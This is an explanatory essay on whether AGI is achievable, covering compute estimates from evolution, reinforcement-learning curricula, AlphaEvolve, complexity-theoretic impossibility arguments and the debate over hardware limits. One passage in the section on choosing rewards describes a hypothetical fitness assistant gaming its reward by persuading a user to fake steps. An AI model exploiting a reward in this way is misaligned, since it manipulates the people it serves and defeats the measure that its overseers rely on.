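Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her average. (Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵.) Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead and estimated that about 10²⁵ are alive at once. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, but the least demanding neuron model they mention needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which makes the lower figure 10³⁴. A computer running at that speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

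Cotra estimates that Grok 4's training used as much computation as the world's nervous systems perform in 50 seconds. Present methods are therefore far more efficient than evolution at producing some abilities. Part of this efficiency comes from training on text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution.

Sempere objects that a simulation of neurons must also include a world for them to respond to, just as a program that learns Go needs a Go board. He doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be. The game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while meteorologists use a supercomputer of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to simulate the atmosphere alone, and only coarsely. If simulating the world took as much computation as simulating the neurons, the total would only double. The world's share could run one copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, but it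 would provide only 10,000 FLOP/s for each nematode's surroundings. Nobody knows whether the worms would need more detail than that. Shulman and Bostrom think the best world for evolving intelligence would probably not resemble nature, since engineers could design one that rewarded abstract reasoning more directly.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but found it hard to make progress. They instead proposed upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by converting energy from the sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain. These bounds are less secure than they look, because they must count only a very small part of the sunlight that reached the Earth in 600 million years. All of that sunlight, converted at the brain's efficiency, comes to more than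 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Nobody needs to copy evolution's waste, either. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 25 off Cotra's figure leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, or ten seconds on a single modern chip. That range is too wide to predict when AGI will arrive. Rerunning evolution without these reductions would take more computation than is currently available, so the engineering position depends on Turing's claim that people can direct the search.

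### Training environments

The most common way to direct the search today is reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. The model might have to repair a faulty program, for example, and a checker then runs tests that the model can't see. In one widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average:

change in weights ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log pᵢ

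Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and ∇log pᵢ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25.

If every attempt fails, all the terms are zero and the model learns nothing. A task that the model solves once in a thousand tries gives no signal in about 98% of such groups. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks just beyond what the model can already do, and someone has to write this curriculum, which is nurture in a fairly literal sense.

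In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton argue that experience of this kind will come to matter more than human data. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They want future agents to learn from a single stream of experience over years, with rewards measured in the world. For instance, a fitness assistant might be rewarded based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent that learned for years would need continual learning, so the proposal calls for a new method as well as better schooling.

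The computer scientist Jeff Clune would automate the curriculum too. His 2019 proposal for "AI-generating algorithms" called for automated searches for network designs, learning algorithms and the environments in which to learn. He and his colleagues tried the search for environments in a program called POET, which pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The program alters the courses at random and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains each walker on its own course and regularly tests whether a walker from another course does better there. Some walkers crossed courses that direct training never solved, because they had learned useful skills on other courses. This is good evidence that training on other courses can help, but people chose the kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so POET could not create courses that teach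 unrelated skills such as algebra.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, gives a different account of nurture. She argues that childhood evolved to manage the conflict between exploring and exploiting. Adults feed and protect children, so children can try things that bring no reward. She compares growing up to simulated annealing, a search method that accepts a step that makes the result worse by d with probability e^(−d/T) and gradually lowers the temperature T. It accepts a step that is worse by 1 about 61% of the time at T = 2, and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. In one experiment, Gopnik and colleagues showed preschool children and adults a machine that lit up only when particular blocks were on it together. The children were more likely than the adults to work out this unusual rule.

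On Gopnik's account, a training environment that rewards only finished tasks leaves out much of what a childhood provides. Engineers can add a reward for exploring, but a simple one fails. A system that earns points whenever it sees something it cannot predict will watch random static on a television indefinitely.

### Evolving programs with a language model

Another group of systems keeps Turing's variation and selection but applies them to programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Its most famous result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the schoolbook method and 49 with Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

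*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve attacked the problem. A table of numbers T represents the whole calculation, and any method with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing T as a sum of R simple pieces, u ⊗ v ⊗ w. The aim is to bring the error ‖T − Σ u ⊗ v ⊗ w‖² to zero with as few pieces as possible. The user doesn't ask the language model for the pieces. The model's job is to improve a program that searches for them, and one round goes roughly like this:

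1. A person supplies instructions, an evaluator and a starting program, which can be an ordinary optimiser that adjusts the pieces to reduce the error.
2. The system takes a program from its database and puts it into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes a change, such as a new way to combine local search with longer-range planning.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores what it finds.
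5. If the program is correct and scores well, it goes into the database, where later rounds can build on it.

Keeping only the best program could trap the search in a dead end. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into separate populations, called islands, or keep good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones.

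AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. *The Little Scientist* (2026) calls this the first improvement on Strassen's method for such matrices in 56 years. The saving is about 2% for a 4×4 matrix, but it grows to about 12% for a matrix with 4,096 rows, because a program can apply the method at six nested levels. The paper also reports that AlphaEvolve set new records on about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems.

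Researchers soon found that they needed less machinery. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that has no database of programs and calls a language model once per round. It broke ten circle-packing records for $28. Other 2026 successors include AdaEvolve and EvoX. If a loop this simple is enough, the language model's proposals probably matter more than elaborate selection, at least on problems like packing. This supports Turing's hunch that intelligent mutations would beat random ones. *The Little Scientist* goes further by making the model predict why a change should help before trying it. This requires running experiments one after another, whereas an evolutionary search can run many at once.

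These results have a large gap as evidence about AGI. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve searches without retraining the language model. The search produces a better program for multiplying matrices, but the model that wrote it is no more capable than before. Another system, TTT-Discover, does adapt the model's weights, but to one problem at a time. Turing wanted to select better learners, which are much harder to score.

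### Joining models, memory and tools

Some engineers think most of the parts needed for AGI already exist. *AGI Systems*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning engineering, argues that AGI mainly requires systems integration, not an algorithmic breakthrough. It compares a single all-purpose model to a chief executive who also does the accounting, engineering and legal work. It recommends instead a design in which one component delegates to others that look things up, run calculations or check for safety. Developers could then improve one component without retraining the rest, and could trace a mistake to the component that caused it.

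This view is partly right. The chapter lists forgetting yesterday's conversation among the failures of current models, and products that save notes outside the network have since dealt with much of that. But it also lists causal reasoning and continuous learning. It describes continuous learning as something the finished system would have to coordinate, but a company can't integrate a component that nobody has built. Errors also compound when parts are joined. If a job passes through ten components that are each right 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time unless something catches the mistakes.

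### Whether evolution is the right model

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that copying people can teach a model to keep learning, also rejects the comparison between AGI development and evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he defines the comparison by three features: an automatic search produces the intelligent system, the search does most of the design work, and the finished system can think without the search running. He expects AGI development to lack at least one of these features.

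He prefers to compare the genome to the program code that engineers write. Learning during a person's life corresponds to training, and an adult's behaviour to that of the trained model. The engineers take the place of evolution. He points out that people who wanted machines to fly studied wings and air, rather than breeding thousands of random machines and keeping the ones that stayed up longest.

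Byrnes also argues, more specifically, that automatic search works best for finding programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks fits this description, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to cope with every shape and colour of truck, whereas a learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer to show whether it is any good. He also thinks a learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles that people can discover. At the time he wrote, people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

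That record has had an exception since 2025, when a DeepMind team published a reinforcement-learning rule found by an automatic search. The rule beat the hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the search and the form the rule could take, so Byrnes could reasonably count the result as a machine filling in part of a human design.

His argument seriously weakens plans for rerunning evolution and somewhat weakens Clune's. It barely affects Turing's proposal, because the child machine was a program that people write and then teach, much as in Byrnes's own comparison. But it does weaken the claim that no ingredient is missing. Byrnes expects AGI to need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, just as nobody had invented the transformer in 2015. If he is right, much of what people call engineering will be the search for those algorithms.

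### Choosing what to reward

Even with a good learner, someone has to decide what to reward. Natural selection needed no such decision, since creatures survived or didn't, and intelligence was a by-product in a few lineages. Turing left the decision to "the judgment of the experimenter", but a computer that scores millions of attempts needs something more exact. *EvoMaestro* (2026) gives two conditions for evolving programs: the solution must be a program that a computer can run, and there must be a sufficiently reliable way to score it automatically. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions, while running a school or choosing a research topic meets neither.

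Byrnes expects engineers to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious and then proceed by trial and error. This has worked well where a wrong answer is easy to spot. Elsewhere, a convenient measure can differ from what people want, and systems learn to exploit the difference. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant could raise its score by persuading a user to wear the step counter while shaking one leg. They sensibly suggest using the user's feedback to correct the reward as the system learns, but users can only correct faults they notice. The reward may also come too late. If it takes five years to find out whether a research project was worthwhile, a system that has to wait for the result gets very few chances to learn.

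Defenders of the engineering view can reply that schools educate children without an exact definition of intelligence. Schools use many imperfect tests, and most pupils learn things that no test covers. Training on thousands of varied tasks might work in the same way if the skills carry over to tasks without a checker. Until experiments settle whether they do, choosing the reward is an unsolved research problem that many people are working on, and calling it "engineering" slightly overstates how well it is understood.

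Developers could also reward learning itself, by scoring each candidate on how quickly it masters unfamiliar tasks. This approach would select for intelligence as Chollet measures it, and it comes closest to what Turing proposed. It is expensive, because every score requires a whole education. If one education takes the compute of a human lifetime, at about $1.4 million, testing a thousand candidates costs $1.4 billion and testing a million costs $1.4 trillion. Engineers could give most candidates much shorter educations, but only if early performance predicts how well a learner will do in the end.

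## Whether computation has limits that rule general intelligence out

Turing's plan to build a child machine, teach it and keep the best learners can work only if the search ends in a reasonable time and runs on computers that people can build. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that the first condition can't be met. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they set out to prove mathematically that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a practical amount of time. Tim Dettmers argues that the second condition can't be met, because he thinks chips have almost stopped improving.

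### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't deny that a program with human abilities could exist. Their claim is about finding such a program. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect unlimited error-free examples of what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

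Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random choice would:

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation written as a string of n bits, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might choose any of 10, random choice looks human 1% of the time. The program has to beat that 1% by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

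Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this task is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n². When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁵ steps a second about 40 million years. They argue that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it (this is roughly the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

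### How the proof works

The proof borrows a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy because the two cases are so different, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. They then argue by contradiction:

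1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is none.

Random guessing gets about 5,000 of 10,000 new examples right, give or take 50, so a program that gets 5,300 right is almost certainly doing better than chance. Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the method assumed in the first step can't exist.

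Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of a mind such as language. They also rule out building the parts separately and joining them, because a fast way to do that would be a fast way to build the whole. They argue that current systems seem human because people test them badly, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This last argument makes their position hard to check, because any result that might count against it can be dismissed as poor testing.

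### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails at the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The step is valid only if the method has to learn from every distribution of examples that a computer can generate quickly. But then the theorem means only that no method quickly learns every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have assumed since the 1980s.

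Guerzhoy checks this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is a beginner's programming exercise.

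Van Rooij has defended the theorem by stressing that it covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. It allows distributions full of strings that no person would write, whereas real human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess make moves that follow the rules.

The objection also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

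### Worst cases and typical cases

Two rules show why this matters. Both take 128 yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. The first returns yes if more than half the facts are yes. The second encrypts the facts with a secret 128-bit key and returns the first bit of the result. A computer with the key can run the second rule almost as easily as the first.

A learner that counts will quickly pick up the first rule from examples. For the second, if the cipher is good, no known method is much better than trying the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, which would take about 10¹⁶ years at 10¹⁵ keys a second. A method that learns the first rule but fails on the second doesn't solve AI-by-Learning as the proof requires. But people don't do 128-bit encryption in their heads, and the method would be a bad way to learn human behaviour only if they behaved like the cipher.

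Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. The general problem is intractable if P ≠ NP, but it is easy when each condition involves only two variables. "A or B" then means that if A is false, B must be true, and a computer can follow these consequences from one variable to the next. Anyone who calls a particular puzzle hard therefore has to check which kind it is.

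People can encrypt a message by hand if they have enough paper, so part of human behaviour might resemble the cipher. Guerzhoy considers whether this would repair the proof. He notes that the data would often include the intermediate steps, which might make the rule much easier to learn. If an adversary removed those steps and kept the key secret, the task would become impossible, but failure at it would show nothing interesting about intelligence.

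A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same patterns everywhere in an image, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A learner with the right biases can succeed where a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy says that overlooking these biases isn't the error in the existing proof. He accepts that engineers might never find the right ones for AGI, and claims only that nobody has proved they can't.

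Children are good evidence that suitable biases exist. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people's mental abilities must run in a realistic time on limited resources. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the tractable cognition thesis. Growing up also takes a realistic time, since a child comes to behave like an adult within about twenty years, so something in the child's brain or surroundings must make human behaviour learnable. This doesn't show that engineers can reproduce it, and evolution may have needed a very long search to find it.

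*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, claims more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe how deterministic, fully general methods behave in the limit. The theorem isn't restricted to deterministic methods, since it covers methods that use chance and usually fail. But the post's point about behavior in the limit does apply, because the theorem describes how difficulty grows as situations get longer and gives no figure for situations of the length people actually face.

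Language models are a concrete example, because writing is a form of human behaviour. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 possible tokens could plausibly come next in some sentence. Random choice would pick one of them 0.1% of the time, while a current model does so nearly every time. The theorem allows this, since it permits success at any fixed length. But the model's success contradicts van Rooij and colleagues' remark that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard, at least for this kind of behaviour. And if a machine can succeed at a fixed length here, the theorem can't rule out success across the situations of a human life.

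*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the same combination on a larger scale. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any solution they can quickly check, including the keys to most codes. According to the post, AI has already brought most of the benefits people would expect from P equalling NP, while the codes remain unbroken. Machine learning can evidently do well on useful versions of hard problems without making the hardest versions any easier.

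Later work has mostly agreed with Guerzhoy. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts such arguments by the limit they invoke and finds that even those that can be formalized fall far short of proof. They usually fall short because cognitive science hasn't defined the task well enough or because a worst-case result doesn't cover the average case.

### Systems that nobody can model

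Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach the same conclusion as van Rooij and colleagues from a different argument. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, so nobody can engineer an equivalent. They particularly emphasise non-ergodic environments, where, roughly, even a very long record of the past doesn't show the range of what may happen. A die is ergodic because enough throws show how often each face comes up, whereas politics is non-ergodic because a revolution can change which events are possible afterwards.

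Defenders of AGI have two theoretical replies. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds that a computer can simulate any physical process, and a set of theorems shows that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function. Landgrebe and Smith reject both replies. The second is weaker than it sounds, because proving that a suitable network exists doesn't help if training can't find it.

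But their argument assumes that building an intelligent system requires predicting what it will do, which is doubtful. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year, yet weather simulations produce storms that behave much like real ones. People also manage in non-ergodic surroundings without an accurate model of them, by noticing when something has changed and adjusting. A machine would need to do the same through continual learning. That is a serious difficulty for systems with frozen weights, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

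Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores are unreliable because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their systems to the tests. To the extent this is true, it weakens the evidence that present systems are intelligent, but it doesn't support the claim that future systems can't be.

### Moving numbers to where the arithmetic happens

Dettmers makes a physical argument that doesn't require anything to be impossible in principle. A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. He argues that as transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves much faster than that of moving data. Caches, the small memories inside a processor, show why, since larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but respond more slowly because signals have further to travel. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s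 on one chip, but couldn't supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

The problem is already severe when a chip runs a language model for a single user. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reads about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. Suppose it runs a model with 30 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. To produce one token, it has to read all 60 billion bytes, which takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two FLOP per weight, or 6 × 10¹⁰ in total, which the chip can do in 0.06 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip serves about 300 users at once, it can read each weight once for all of them and keep those circuits much busier. This is why, as Dettmers says, companies need many users to run large models efficiently.

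He overstates one part of this when he writes that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip and that the arithmetic circuits are trivial in comparison. On Google's TPU v2, an AI chip from 2017, memory took up 44% of the silicon and arithmetic 39%. Designers of a chip for one kind of calculation can evidently give arithmetic a large share, though the balance may have shifted since then.

His main claim about hardware is that performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once. These include 16-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying matrices, fast memory stacked beside the processor, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. As a rough check, Carlsmith's figures imply that $10,000 bought about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020. An H100 cost around $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a dollar bought about three times as much.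 By that measure performance per cost hadn't peaked, although a threefold gain is modest by the standards of earlier decades.

The step to 4-bit numbers shows how these features work and why their gains are limited. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains that a 4-bit number in this format can take only 15 values, so the chip stores a separate scale for each block of 16 numbers and one more for the whole table. The largest of the 15 values is 6, so if the largest number in a block is 0.3, the scale is 0.05. The chip then rounds a weight of 0.11 to 0.10, the nearest value it can express. Each block's scale takes 8 bits, which brings storage to about 4.5 bits per number and cuts the data to be moved by almost three-quarters compared with 16-bit numbers. Nobody can repeat that saving, because a number needs at least one bit.

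Falling chip prices used to offset the exponential cost of scaling, so companies could get steady improvement for a roughly steady increase in spending. Dettmers thinks this offset has ended. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling had one more year, perhaps two, before further improvement became physically infeasible. He expected improvements in how chips are connected into racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

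### How much capacity is going to waste

Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level software for chips, published a reply within days. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument. The best training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models often uses less than 10%. Developers had also barely begun to train with 4-bit numbers. The models of 2025 were built on older hardware, so they didn't yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 new chips could produce.

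Not all of the idle capacity can be used, however. In the single-user example, the chip does almost no arithmetic because it is waiting for memory, which is Dettmers's complaint. Better software can reduce the waiting by grouping users or rearranging the calculation to need fewer reads, but it can't make the memory faster. Even perfect use of a chip would allow only five times as much computation as today's 20%.

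A more cautious estimate might assume that the use of each chip doubles to 40% and that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training gains another factor of two. Developers have shown that a network trained mostly in 4 bits, with a final stage in 16 bits, can reach the same loss as one trained entirely in 16. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have about 400,000 new chips in 2026, with a combined speed roughly ten times that of 100,000 H100s. Together, these three factors give 40 times the compute. If methods have improved threefold a year, the growth figures in Alexander's review imply that training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 40-fold headroom would last just under three years. Fu's evidence is therefore a good answer to the claim that scaling is about to stop, but it delays the limit only a little.

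Dettmers and Fu debated the question in January 2026. According to the episode notes for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), they agree that AI's value depends on how widely people can use it, and both recommend AI agents for everyday work. Fu said that agents were now good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. If he is right, AI models can help recover some of the chip capacity that current software wastes.

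Some of Dettmers's own work also supports Fu. He took an open model with 8 billion weights that scored about 0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing bugs in real software. Without needing a better chip, he raised its score to 24%, close to GPT-4o's 25%, mainly by fixing how it used its tools. For example, the model often miscopied function names, and a program that looked up the closest real name raised the score to 7%.

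He replies that methods also have diminishing returns, because most new ideas refine old ones, and he considers the transformer close to the best design that physics allows. But he gives no measurement to support this, and methods are estimated to get three times as much from the same compute each year, which counts against it. He also writes that small companies such as Moonshot AI have reached frontier performance without many resources. As he says, that would be bad news for companies that have spent heavily on chips, but it also means that a limit on chips needn't limit what AI can do.

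### Dettmers's earlier forecast

Dettmers had predicted a similar limit around 2020, when he was a PhD student. He wrote on LessWrong, as tim_dettmers, about barriers such as the size of atoms, the speed of light and the heat a surface can shed. He expected hardware to reach all of them "within a couple of years" and models to improve little after that. He thought a further two orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, plus one or two more from networks that are easier to spread across many chips.

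His timing was clearly wrong. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) and Grok 4, and the models improved a great deal. If "capability" meant compute, this growth is about 3.2 orders of magnitude, near the lower end of his total of three to four. But it took longer than he expected and didn't end in a standstill. He also argued that chips were so hard to connect well that adding more would soon stop helping. Companies have since trained models on clusters of 100,000 chips, so engineers dealt with that barrier much better than he expected.

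The newer forecast's two years run to the end of 2027, so it hasn't failed as the older one did, but the early evidence is against it. Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau in late 2025, and models continued to improve in 2026. Some of that improvement came from better methods, so it doesn't settle whether he is right about hardware.

In the same comment he argued that no ordinary computer will ever come near what the brain does on 20 watts. The size of that gap depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 35 times as many as an H100 that draws 700 watts. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it performs about 35 million times as many. By Carlsmith's limit method, physics would allow an ideal computer to do about 250 million times as much per joule as an H100, though nobody knows how to build one.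 The barriers Dettmers describes therefore come from manufacturing silicon chips and not from the laws of physics alone. An AGI also needn't match the brain's 20 watts, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

### Power, memory, text and money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, examined the practical limits in 2024. Its study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 400 times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4.

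| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing signals through the network | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power was the tightest limit. Epoch estimated that a run of this size would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming chips would use a quarter as much energy per operation by 2030. If chips stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, the run would need about 24 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Their average power demand would rise by about 60 gigawatts, so the world could plausibly generate enough power for the run. Getting 6 gigawatts to a single site, or to several linked ones, before 2030 is much harder.

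Epoch identified advanced packaging (joining the processor and its memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory (the fast, stacked kind on Dettmers's list) as two bottlenecks in chip production. If arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory, the supply of memory chips will become more important, since extra processors are of little use without enough memory.

At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its full speed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $280 billion. Running the chips at 60% and using 4-bit numbers to do the arithmetic four times as fast would cut the cost to about $46 billion. This difference gives the dispute between Dettmers and Fu practical consequences, because far more investors would pay the lower price.

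The shortage of training text looked much worse in 2023. In December of that year, Patel wrote a debate between an optimist and a sceptic about scaling. The sceptic extrapolated from scaling laws to estimate that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and 100,000 times as much data as was available. The Chinchilla rules give a similar shortfall. With six FLOP per weight per token and 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, while the largest training sets then had around 10¹³.

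The arithmetic was right, but it depended on a guess that a model would need 10³⁵ FLOP. Grok 4's training used about 200 million times less. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge says he developed with Claude is correct, a model can do a large part of high-level scientific work long before anyone trains one at that scale.

By the same rules, Epoch's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training a network on the same text about four times helps almost as much as training it on new text, which reduces the need to 200 trillion distinct tokens. Epoch estimated that text, images, audio and video would supply the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Where a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning also produces its own data, as AlphaProof did with its 100 million proofs.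 Data may still be scarce for particular jobs, but the general shortage is far smaller than the sceptic feared.

### What would settle the dispute

To repair the intractability argument, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then prove that the distribution of that behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks that would be very difficult. A proof that covered only some behaviours would also have to show that an AGI needs them, because an AGI doesn't need to do every hard task, such as guessing secret keys.

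The hardware dispute should be much easier to settle, because companies will produce most of the evidence anyway. If Dettmers is right, the price of a 16-bit operation should barely fall between now and the end of 2027. The comparison has to be at the same precision, because a switch to numbers with fewer bits could otherwise be mistaken for a better chip. If Fu is right, the largest training runs should use well over 20% of their chips' capacity, and models trained on the newest clusters should be clearly better than those trained on the old ones.

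Even a firm limit on hardware would rule out AGI only if AGI needed more compute than the limit allowed. Epoch's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 200,000 times the estimate for a human lifetime, but only one 5,000th of the 10³³ in Cotra's forecast, which was based on the methods of 2020. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, a run of that size would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than she thought necessary. If they had stopped improving in 2025, it would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³¹, a twentieth of her estimate.

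## Whether machines can learn as quickly and as continually as people

Limits on chips and data would matter much less if machines could learn with as little computation and data as a child needs. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) estimates that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Over twelve years, 100 million words is about 23,000 a day. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words, which is 150,000 times as much. Even a large error in the estimate for children would not close that gap. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would hear 105 million words by age four, and it calls that rate ludicrously high.

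### Counting words and counting bytes

LeCun counts bytes instead of words. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, he takes 20 trillion tokens at three bytes each, which makes 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumes that the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2 MB/s ≈ 115 TB

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version of the argument based on all the text on the internet, about 100 terabytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

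The two counts lead to opposite conclusions. If words matter, the child has had a tiny fraction of the model's data and must learn far more efficiently, so machines need a better algorithm. If bytes matter, the child has had about twice as much data as the model and may not be an efficient learner, in which case machines would mainly need different data, such as video. The byte count also weakens LeCun's own example of the teenage driver, who by the same arithmetic has taken in around 500 terabytes through the eyes.

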